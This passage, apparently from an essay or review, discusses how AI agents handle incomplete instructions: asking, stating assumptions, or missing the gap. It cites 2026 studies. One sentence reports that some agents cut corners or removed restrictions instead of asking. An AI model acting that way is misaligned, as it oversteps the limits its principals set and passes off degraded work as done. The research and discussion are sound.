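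Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows something is missing and has estimates of where to find it. Current agents often don't meet these assumptions. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with incomplete instructions, concludes that agents lack reliable ways to recognise missing information and to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. Some agents in the study cut corners or removed restrictions instead of asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague requests by whether the agent asks a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing the gap.

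Stating an assumption takes less of the person's time than asking a question and still lets them correct it, but an agent can do this only if it notices that information is missing. A hospital's router can learn from thousands of similar patients how much asking usually helps. An agent with an unfamiliar task has no such history, so it has to work out from the request itself what the person may have left out.
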